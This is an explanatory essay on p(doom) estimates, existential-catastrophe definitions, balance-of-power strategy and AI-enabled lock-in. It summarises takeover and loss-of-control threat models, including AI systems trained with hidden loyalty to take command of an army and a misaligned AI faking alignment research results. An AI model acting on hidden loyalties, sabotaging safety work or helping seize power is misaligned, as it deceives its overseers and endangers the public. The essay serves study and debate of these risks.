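# Is a 10 percent risk of AI catastrophe consistent with a strategy of holding the situation steady?

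## The question and the terms it uses

People who work on artificial intelligence use p(doom) to mean a person's best guess at the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Many put it near 10 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his figure for a terrible outcome had fallen from about 10 percent to 8 or 9. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose own guess is similar, called it "almost a maximally inconvenient probability".

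It seems that anyone who gives such a number should either be alarmed or explain why they are not. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Yet many people with a p(doom) in this range favour a middle course. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also asks developers to slow down enough to get through safely. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, looks for measures that could win support both from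 people who want an indefinite pause and from people who want to race China. One of his eleven priorities is to maintain a balance of power.

One explanation is that stopping alone could make matters worse. Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with rough numbers in a comment under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In his example, a careful company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going right if it builds the technology quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else in the race does. If the company quits, the others continue and the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 points. So a company can believe there is a 20 percent risk and still have a reason to continue.

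That argument counts against stopping alone but has little bearing on everybody stopping together. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) holds that only many years of slowdown would make the risk very small. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. A p(doom) of 10 percent doesn't settle either of Lifland's disagreements with Amodei, which are about what is feasible and about how long it will take to learn to safely build superintelligent AI (AI far better than people at nearly everything).

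### What p(doom) and existential catastrophe mean

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and speakers differ on what counts as catastrophe. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees a deeper problem, which is that a single probability hides how much is unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, you would estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. But the unseen sides might have no stars or three, so the true chance could be as low as 1 in 6 or as high as 4 in 6. Lohn thinks the uncertainty about AI comes more from ignorance than from randomness.

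Two people can therefore give the same number and mean different things by it. In Lohn's example, a p(doom) of 25 percent fits someone who is 25 percent certain of catastrophe and 75 percent certain that none will come. It also fits someone with almost no evidence either way. This difference matters for strategy because the person with little evidence benefits more from extra time to learn about the risk.

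A p(doom) also depends on what its holder expects people to do. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, since the choices of developers and governments change the odds. Wiblin, in the 80,000 Hours interview, speaks of the probability of AI going rogue "on the path that we're on now". Someone else's 10 percent may already assume that governments will act in time. An estimate that includes this assumption does not support leaving things alone, because it is low only if people intervene.

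The "doom" in p(doom) usually means an existential catastrophe, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A temporary disaster doesn't meet this definition. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, which would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover.

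A totalitarian regime would count as an existential catastrophe if it covered the world and never ended. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses this case to argue that a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. Advanced technology might let an oppressive regime take permanent control of the whole world, so that most people who ever live afterwards live badly, even though humanity survives. Greaves also points out an awkward consequence of judging catastrophes purely by their results. A person living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall.

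In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had. In the third, flawed realisation, it gets that technology, but in a way that wastes most of its value and cannot be put right. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, a good start goes permanently wrong later. A strategy that kept the world as it is for ever would therefore lead to permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

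### What "holding steady" can mean

Holding the situation steady means preserving some feature of the present. People who use such language may mean preserving the course the world is on, the level of AI capability, or the distribution of power, and these aims conflict.

Staying on the present course means that companies keep building AI, governments keep regulating it about as much as they do now, and nobody attempts a large change of direction. The situation still changes under this policy. Suppose one company's models become good enough to do most of that company's own research. Its next models would then arrive faster, and those would speed up the ones after them, even though no law or policy had changed. According to Todd, the projects that are furthest ahead can extend their lead this way until a single company commands the equivalent of a whole country's workforce.

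Competition pushes AI capability upward, so holding it steady takes deliberate action. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing automated AI development. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace for everyone.

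A freeze by one developer also changes the balance of power. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for six weeks while its rivals keep working loses a good part of such a lead.

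A freeze by everyone at once would avoid that, but someone would have to enforce it, and enforcement carries its own danger. Bostrom counts a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as a possible route to permanent stagnation. A pause of a few years with a way to end it differs from such a regime, but it would be difficult to build an authority that is strong enough to impose the pause without being strong enough to prolong it indefinitely.

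Holding the distribution of power steady means that those who are strong or weak now stay roughly so, whatever happens to the technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rapid advances in AI could rupture the balance of power between states and make war between great powers more likely. To prevent that, either leaders must wait or followers must catch up. Todd suggests that countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea build up their own expertise, data centres and perhaps even a leading AI laboratory. This would make it harder for the United States to dominate, but it would also add another developer to the race, which pushes capability up.

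Bostrom has a general objection to holding still. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or in space for a long time, but not in midair. If the crew hover to save fuel, they stay up a little longer and then crash. Bostrom thinks humanity is in midair and should look for a safe trajectory rather than a safe place to stop. The analogy is strongest against an open-ended freeze of capability. It proves little against staying on the present course, since that course is itself a trajectory and the dispute is over whether it is safe. A defender of the present distribution of power can fairly reply that a world with several centres of power is still moving, and that when one of them steers badly the others can object.

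Amodei's middle course is mainly about pace. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), describes Anthropic as having sought "a middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast, and argues that developers must now slow the growth of capability. Todd also wants a slowdown, but wants to keep any one company or country from dominating the future as well. This second aim has a long history in international relations theory, where it is called the balance of power.

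### The balance of power and what would keep it in place

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no actor can impose its will on all the others. Campbell and Burns, in an encyclopedia article on American foreign relations, quote an older formulation, a "just equilibrium" that keeps any nation from becoming "sufficiently strong to enforce its will upon the rest". The actors don't have to be equal, and in the case of AI they may include companies as well as states, and eventually AI systems themselves.

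Campbell and Burns find the phrase ambiguous. It can mean a condition toward which international life always tends, or statesmen's duty to watch for threats to the balance and repair it. Someone who believes in the tendency has much less reason to act than someone who believes only in the duty.

Theorists disagree about whether power tends to return to balance, a dispute described on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Kenneth Waltz argued that states are inclined to act in ways that repeatedly restore the balance of power because they have no common authority above them. Other schools hold that imbalance is the natural condition and that dominant powers keep emerging. Buterin worries that both sides learned from a world without superintelligent AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says any political theory built on past experience would imply that many AIs in many hands are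 better than a single central one, but that this arrangement could be very unstable with superintelligent AI.

Wiblin's summary, which Buterin accepts, is that actors of similar strength compromise and do not attack one another because none is far enough ahead. This can last without anyone maintaining it only if two assumptions hold.

One is that the transition is smooth, meaning that power shifts gradually enough for rivals to keep pace and correct their mistakes. Buterin illustrates this with two actors whose strengths are 100 and 80. If both double every year, after three years they are at 800 and 640, and the ratio between them is unchanged. If an actor's growth speeds up as it gets stronger, the ratio increases. The worst case is a single leap, such as a discovery that multiplies one actor's computing power by 100, after which the leader may find all the other improvements first. Not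 everyone expects such a leap. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on AI and geopolitics, proposes a strategy for a long transition that consists of many accumulating steps and confers power unevenly.

The other assumption is that relations between the actors are trade-like, meaning that each gains more from exchange than from seizing what the others have. A country that wants its neighbour's computer chips will usually buy them if an invasion would wreck the factories. It has less reason to buy if it can take the factories intact, or if it no longer needs anything the neighbour's people produce.

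Neither assumption implies the other. Power might shift slowly, over decades, and still leave one party so strong that it would gain by seizing what others have. Or relations might be entirely commercial until one party suddenly leaps ahead and no longer needs its customers.

If both assumptions hold, the balance largely preserves itself, and people who want to keep it have little to do except avoid upsetting it. If either fails, somebody has to maintain the balance deliberately. That might mean spreading defensive technology, as Buterin proposes, deterring rivals from a sudden bid for dominance, or agreeing with them to slow down. Holding steady then becomes an active policy that has drawbacks and opponents and can fail.

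Even a stable balance between AI companies protects against only some of the catastrophes that p(doom) may count. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of making it pursue the aims they intend. Axios quotes him as adding that "most people could die". Five evenly matched companies could each lose control of their own systems, causing a catastrophe even though the balance between them had held.

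The estimate therefore leads to the strategy only if three conditions hold, and each needs its own test. First, most of the 10 percent must come from dangers that a balance of power could reduce. Second, a risk of that size must be compatible with a response short of stopping AI development. Third, either power must shift smoothly and rivals must prefer to trade, or deliberate measures must be able to keep the balance when power shifts abruptly or rivals don't prefer to trade.

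## What the 10 percent counts and where it comes from

The same beliefs about AI can produce a p(doom) of 20 percent or 44 percent, depending on which bad outcomes a person includes. Most people who publish a figure don't show how they reached it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has explained enough of his reasoning to show how the definition of doom changes the figure.

### One set of beliefs and several totals

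Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, builds his estimate around what he calls the point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to kill everyone at once, or it might control so much of the government and the economy that people could no longer agree on a change of course and carry it out. It would also need to keep itself going afterwards by producing power and running data centres without human help. Alexander expects AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to come first, and thinks it about as likely as not that the point of no return follows within ten years.

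He estimates a 20 percent chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate humanity. Since people could no longer stop them, he also uses 20 percent as his p(doom). The figure assumes companies keep putting about as much effort into safety as they do now. If they did only what normal commercial incentives encourage, his estimate would be 50 percent.

Alexander's main reason for optimism is that AI may solve the alignment problem in time. He thinks the least capable AI that could solve it might not need to be cleverer than the best human researchers, because a company could run a million copies of it to do what would amount to centuries of work. If this AI arrives before any AI passes the point of no return, people can use it to align its successors. The plan fails if alignment is much harder to automate than dangerous skills are, or if a misaligned AI deliberately does the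 research badly. Alexander thinks such sabotage would be harder than it sounds. A misaligned AI would try to pass its own aims on to its successor, so it would have to do good alignment research for itself while giving people fake results, and they might well catch it.

All this concerns only AIs that want people gone. If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees an additional 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned and do it for reasons of their own. They might be loyal to a regime with abhorrent values. Or a nuclear war or a bioweapon might ruin things on the way to superintelligence. This 30 percent applies only to the 80 percent of cases in which humanity escapes elimination, so the total is

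0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, or 44 percent.

Alexander doesn't give that total. It is the p(doom) of anyone who shares his beliefs and uses the term to cover every kind of existential catastrophe. If companies did only what the market rewards, and the 30 percent stayed the same, the total would be 65 percent.

Even the 44 percent depends on what a person counts as a catastrophe. Alexander thinks most AI-enabled coups would probably turn out fine, because a dictator completely secure in a world of plenty would have no reason for brutality except sadism. Someone who counts any permanent dictatorship, however mild, as an existential catastrophe could get a higher total from the same forecast. Alexander also gives a 20 percent chance that the world of 2100 looks like a utopia to its inhabitants but not to us, for example because they are very happy but have given up important parts of human life.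 That might be what Bostrom calls flawed realisation, or people in 2100 might just have different tastes from ours.

A pause in AI development barely changes Alexander's 20 percent estimate. He thinks his true figure is a few points higher without a pause and a few points lower if there may be one, and he rounds both to 20. He reasons that a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and delay doesn't lower a p(doom) that has no end date. His separate forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive do assume no international pause or nuclear war.

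For anyone who wants to keep power balanced, the sources of the risk matter as well as its size. Twenty of the 44 percentage points come from AIs that want to eliminate people. The other 24 come from partial misalignment, bad regimes and war, which Alexander does not divide further. Spreading power among companies and countries protects most directly against one of them seizing control, and that danger accounts for an unknown part of the 24. A balance might also reduce the 20, but only if developers who keep pace with one another take more care, and competition could easily make them take less.

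Paul Christiano published a similar breakdown in *My views on "doom"* in April 2023. He gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover. He also gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. These outcomes overlap but are not the same. An AI takeover could leave most people alive, and a war could kill most people without any AI taking over. A journalist could reasonably have reported his p(doom) as either 20 or 46 percent. His recent warnings are more urgent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will lose control of AI for good, and that this could happen very soon.

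The philosopher Toby Ord gave a well-known early version of the 10 percent figure in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10. His figure includes permanent losses short of extinction, and it already allows for the efforts people will make to prevent such a catastrophe.

### Whether losing power counts as doom

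People disagree over what to include largely because of disempowerment, where humans survive but no longer have a real say over their future. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person can have a low p(doom) and still expect an existential catastrophe. For example, AIs might leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the reachable universe, some 4 billion galaxies, for themselves. Nobody has to die in this future, and many people would not call it doom. It still meets Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost almost everything it could have become. Someone who uses the terms this way could put p(doom) at 20 percent and the chance of existential catastrophe at 90 to 98 percent.

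Nesov thinks such futures are plausible because an AI with slight regard for people would give up almost nothing by letting them live, but a great deal by letting them have the galaxies. He therefore suspects that low p(doom) figures are misleading. They are fairly easy to defend if they count only the very worst outcomes, but listeners may take them to mean that existential risk is low too, which Nesov doesn't think anyone could defend.

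Other LessWrong writers disagree. Some say people judge the future against what they have now, so losing galaxies nobody owns is a disappointment, and it seems absurd to put it in the same category as everyone alive dying violently. One writer doubts that interstellar travel would ever be worth the expense, in which case there may be little to lose. Another counts only a loss of more than about 99.999 percent of humanity's potential, because a future with 1 percent of it could still be incredibly good.

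Another argument is that AIs that chose to spare people would probably have values somewhat like ours and do something good with the rest of the universe. Bostrom's definition allows for this because it covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, which would include AIs built by humans.

These replies are strongest when the disempowerment is mild. They do little to excuse a future in which AIs let people die of diseases the AIs could cure, or in which a government that nobody can influence decides how everyone lives. Nesov's *Levels of Doom* places disempowerment "on the fence" between extinction and a good future, partly because many people already feel both powerless and content. Nesov's standard for a good future requires that humans who want to become far more capable beings have the resources and freedom to do so, with no permanent limit on how much they can matter.

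Nesov also points out that if AIs care about people just enough to preserve some of them, most arguments for expecting extinction become arguments for expecting disempowerment. Showing only that AIs would probably spare us therefore doesn't answer those arguments, whatever one thinks of the galaxies.

In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a regular subject, respondents chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom, on a scale that ran from mass suffering through extinction to greater inequality. About 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Even fewer people answered the follow-up questions, and their median estimates were a 15 percent chance of AI causing mass loss of life and a 15 percent chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. The sample is far too small to generalise from, but a respondent who held both median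 views would report a p(doom) of 15 percent if they excluded disempowerment and 30 percent if they included it.

If we use p(doom) to decide whether to keep power in balance, it has to include disempowerment, because the main purpose of a balance of power is to let everyone keep some say. It should also include any dictatorship that nobody can end.

Ordinary authoritarianism does not count toward the 10 percent, and it looks much more likely. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of experts and of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The experts see a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When the forecast is not conditional on rapid progress, the median forecaster expects the number of authoritarian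 states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The 25 percent is not a p(doom), because the new regimes might fall again, but a balance of power would directly affect this risk.

### What researchers and forecasters answered

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. In answer to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

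The mean answer, 16 percent, is much higher than the median, 5 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found in the same data that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Neither the mean nor the median shows how much the researchers disagreed.

Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question. The main version sets no date, so a respondent might have been thinking of 2030 or of the year 3000. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave some respondents a version with a 100-year limit. Extinction and severe disempowerment share a single question, so nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 5 percent belongs to each.

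The median has since risen to 10 percent in the fourth survey in the series, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes as the largest of its kind at the time. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a guide to possible AI futures, reports that the median doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys and that the question again didn't specify a date. This survey is probably the best statistical basis for saying that AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent, but the answers are two years old. Grace's team published the results in 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the recent advances in what AI can do.

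Forecasters have given much lower figures. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to Globaia, the superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the AI experts put it at 3 percent. Their question was narrower than the one in Grace's surveys, because it excluded disempowerment and anything that happens after 2100. That explains some of the gap between 0.38 and 10 percent, but not the eightfold gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts, who answered the same question.

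The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, the organisers had changed the wording to ask about "unimpeded" AI progress, and the event took place more than two years after Grace's survey. Each of these could have raised the answers, and the study cannot separate their effects.

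A lower bar for catastrophe produces high probabilities even over a short period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 international experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. They thought five would still exceed 10 percent with pragmatic countermeasures, including the centralisation of power. Humanity could recover from a $100 billion loss, so these figures are very weak evidence about p(doom) in the usual sense.

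### Estimates that come with a deadline

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026) reported Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent. The figure is narrower than the answers in Grace's surveys because it counts only human extinction within a decade. It excludes a permanent dictatorship, a world in which AIs rule and people survive, and an extinction in 2045. If Hubinger thinks any of these at all likely, his probability of existential catastrophe must be higher than his published figure.

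One way to compare estimates with different horizons is to convert each of them into a yearly risk. Globaia does this for the forecasting tournament with the formula

1 − P = (1 − p)ⁿ

where P is the chance of disaster over the whole period, p is the chance in any one year and n is the number of years. Over the 75 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' 3 percent at about 1 in 2,500. For comparison, the limit that regulators tolerate for an existing dam is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a burst dam is a local disaster.

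The formula converts Hubinger's estimate to a risk of about 1.05 percent a year, some 26 times the tournament experts' rate. If that annual risk continued until 2100, the total would be about 55 percent, but it probably wouldn't continue. If superintelligence is dangerous mainly when it first appears, most of the risk falls within a few years, and survivors face much less risk afterwards. The annual rate is therefore useful for comparing estimates, but unreliable as a measure of the risk in any particular year.

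Hubinger's and Alexander's estimates also cover different time horizons, so Alexander's 20 percent may not be more pessimistic than Hubinger's figure. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, after Hubinger's decade has ended. Alexander's estimate for the next ten years alone would have to be well below 20 percent.

Other estimates from people at the leading companies vary just as much in what they cover. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sees at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the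 risk of extinction at about 50 percent and names no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Leaving out that condition changes the claim, since Williams may think a slowdown would avert most of the danger.

Some of the most quoted figures are vague about the outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". It also cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who in 2023 put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 percent. Neither phrase mentions extinction or permanence. A collapse that killed a billion people and took a century to repair would seem to fit both descriptions,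 but Bostrom would not call it an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered.

### How much authority the number deserves

Critics of p(doom) complain that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Part of their complaint is about the surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that Grace's questions presuppose existential risk. A researcher who had never thought about extinction might still answer 5 percent when asked for a number, simply because it seems small. Only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team invited took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its dangers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and points out that another survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4 percent.

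The answers aren't always consistent, either. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5 percent. When the question specified that this happened because humans failed to control AI, the median rose to 10 percent, even though a specific cause can't be more probable than all causes combined. Different respondents answered each version, and the median fell close to the boundary between those who answered 5 and those who answered 10, so the inconsistency may be partly chance. Either way, a doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent, such as the one between 2023 and 2024, might mean less than it appears to.

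People who publish careful estimates often say openly that their numbers are rough. Christiano asked readers to treat his 2023 percentages as having half a significant figure. Alexander describes his estimate of when the point of no return will arrive as "a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". He admits that he may be attached to 20 percent partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low, and that people get angry if he offers something as specific as 18 percent. If others choose their numbers the same way, many will settle on round figures like 10 and 20 for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

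Repetition can make a figure look better supported than it is. Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from 33 developers. Their median answer was exactly 10 percent, and 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, far narrower than the researchers' range of 0 to 70 percent. Loss of control was named the most likely cause in 88 percent of the answers.

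Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements. The models' training text includes published polls and other people's estimates, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Someone who asks a chatbot for the risk will therefore hear a consensus that doesn't exist among people. But Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive, which simple copying would not explain. More expensive models tend to be more capable, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and nobody yet knows whether the difference reflects a better understanding of the danger.

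The usual reply to the critics is that decisions need some estimate of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. A company that trains a more powerful model is acting as if the risk were acceptable, and a government that bans such training is acting as if it were not. If both state a number, outsiders can ask what it covers and challenge the reasoning behind it, which is much harder with words like "meaningful" or "serious". Alexander invents what he calls "fake numbers" for the dangers of a long pause so that he can compare them with the danger from AI on the same scale.

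That reply justifies rough estimates. It doesn't justify decisions that depend on whether the risk is 8 percent or 12. The evidence does support the weaker claim that many well-informed people put the risk somewhere between a few percent and a few tens of percent, with superforecasters well below that in 2022. A strategy for a 10 percent risk should therefore also make sense if the true figure is 3 percent or 30. It should say as well which outcomes it would prevent, because estimates of the same size can cover very different ones:

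| Source | Estimate | Outcome counted | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in CBS News | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated |
| Williams, in Klainerman | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Irving, in Klainerman | About 50% | Human extinction | None | None stated |
| Alexander, narrow | 20% | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | None | Safety effort stays at its current level |
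| Alexander, broad | 44% (calculated from his figures) | Elimination or any other permanent curtailment of human potential | None | Safety effort stays at its current level |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | A century | Allows for efforts to prevent it |
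| 2024 survey of researchers, in Globaia | Median 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None |
| 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None |
| 2022 tournament, in Globaia | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | None |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | By 2030 | Business as usual |

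## Why loss of power or dictatorship could be permanent

Some people rank a lasting dictatorship alongside extinction because humanity might never recover from either. A situation that can't be reversed from within is called lock-in. Extinction is an obvious example, but it is much less obvious that a living society could be locked in, since no government in history has made its rule permanent.

A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to remove almost every cause of its own downfall, cutting the yearly risk to about 1 in 1.4 million.

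Past governments fell because foreign powers intervened, rulers aged and died, new technology changed what people valued, or their own people rebelled. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that all of these causes could stop mattering once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that near-permanent institutions will become feasible, but say much less about whether anyone will build one.

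### Taking power without soldiers or officials

Stable authoritarianism is rule by a person or small group whose hold on power AI secures indefinitely. It begins when someone takes power, which until now has required many people to cooperate. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, that officials can refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them, and that an institution fails if its staff walk out. Fisher calls these implicit guardrails and expects them to disappear once institutions are fully automated. Fisher may overestimate how many soldiers would refuse, since armies have fired on crowds many times. But generals are still deterred from attempting a coup because they can't be sure which units will obey.

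*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove the doubt. In the first, a head of state or company openly replaces human staff with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. In the second, the AI systems are secretly loyal to someone. For example, if an army replaced most of its infantry with robots, whoever trained them could hide an instruction to obey someone else, who could then take command of the army at any time. In the third, a few people keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning a coup.

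In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander doubts that the corporate version would work, because he can't construct a coherent account of how it would happen. The chief executive would need help from members of the alignment team and from the security staff who watch for unauthorised changes to an AI's values. He compares this to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare because too many people have to go along with them. Alexander finds the government version scarier, although he thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent it.

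He disputes the premise that a small group could seize power unnoticed. His objection seems strong against a plot at a company where people still do the alignment and security work, but each employee the company replaces with AI leaves one fewer person who might object. The objection has little force when an elected leader openly and legally automates the civil service or the army.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries about the open route in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He imagines AI tax officials who would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. Existing laws don't anticipate mass automated decisions. The US legislature and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to check a government that uses AI to act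 quickly.

Barak thinks that relying on well-designed AI to refuse to take part in a power grab is doomed to fail. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours, whereas an AI on a classified network may see too little to know that it is helping with one. He also doesn't want AI companies to build systems that decide for themselves when to leak state secrets. He would rather give strong AI to the legislature, the courts and the press. An AI inspector could read far more classified material than a human one, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

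### Keeping power

A new dictator still has to deal with opposition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman divide successful rebellions into two kinds: those that the regime's own soldiers and supporters join or allow, and those that succeed despite their resistance. Replacing the supporters with loyal AI prevents the first kind. The second becomes hopeless if the regime controls the economy, because it can then build AI systems and weapons that far outnumber everyone else.

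Such a regime could also watch everybody, since AI would do the watching. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival institution of similar strength or leaving to settle other parts of space. A permanent dictatorship could therefore leave much of daily life alone, including what its subjects read or said, so long as none of it threatened the regime.

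Dictatorships can also change when a dictator dies, because successors often have other ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and his co-authors cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. Together these findings suggest that ageing affects a regime's ideology more than it affects how long its leaders stay in power. A ruler who cured ageing but changed nothing else would probably lose power in one of the other ways.

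A ruler could also hand power to AI systems that pursue his goals after he is gone. They wouldn't age, and the regime could keep copies in many places, so that no fire or assassin could destroy them all. Copying also protects against random errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of making a wrong decision and their errors are independent. If three copies vote, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time:

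3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies the figure falls to about 0.001 percent, and it continues to fall exponentially as the number of copies grows.

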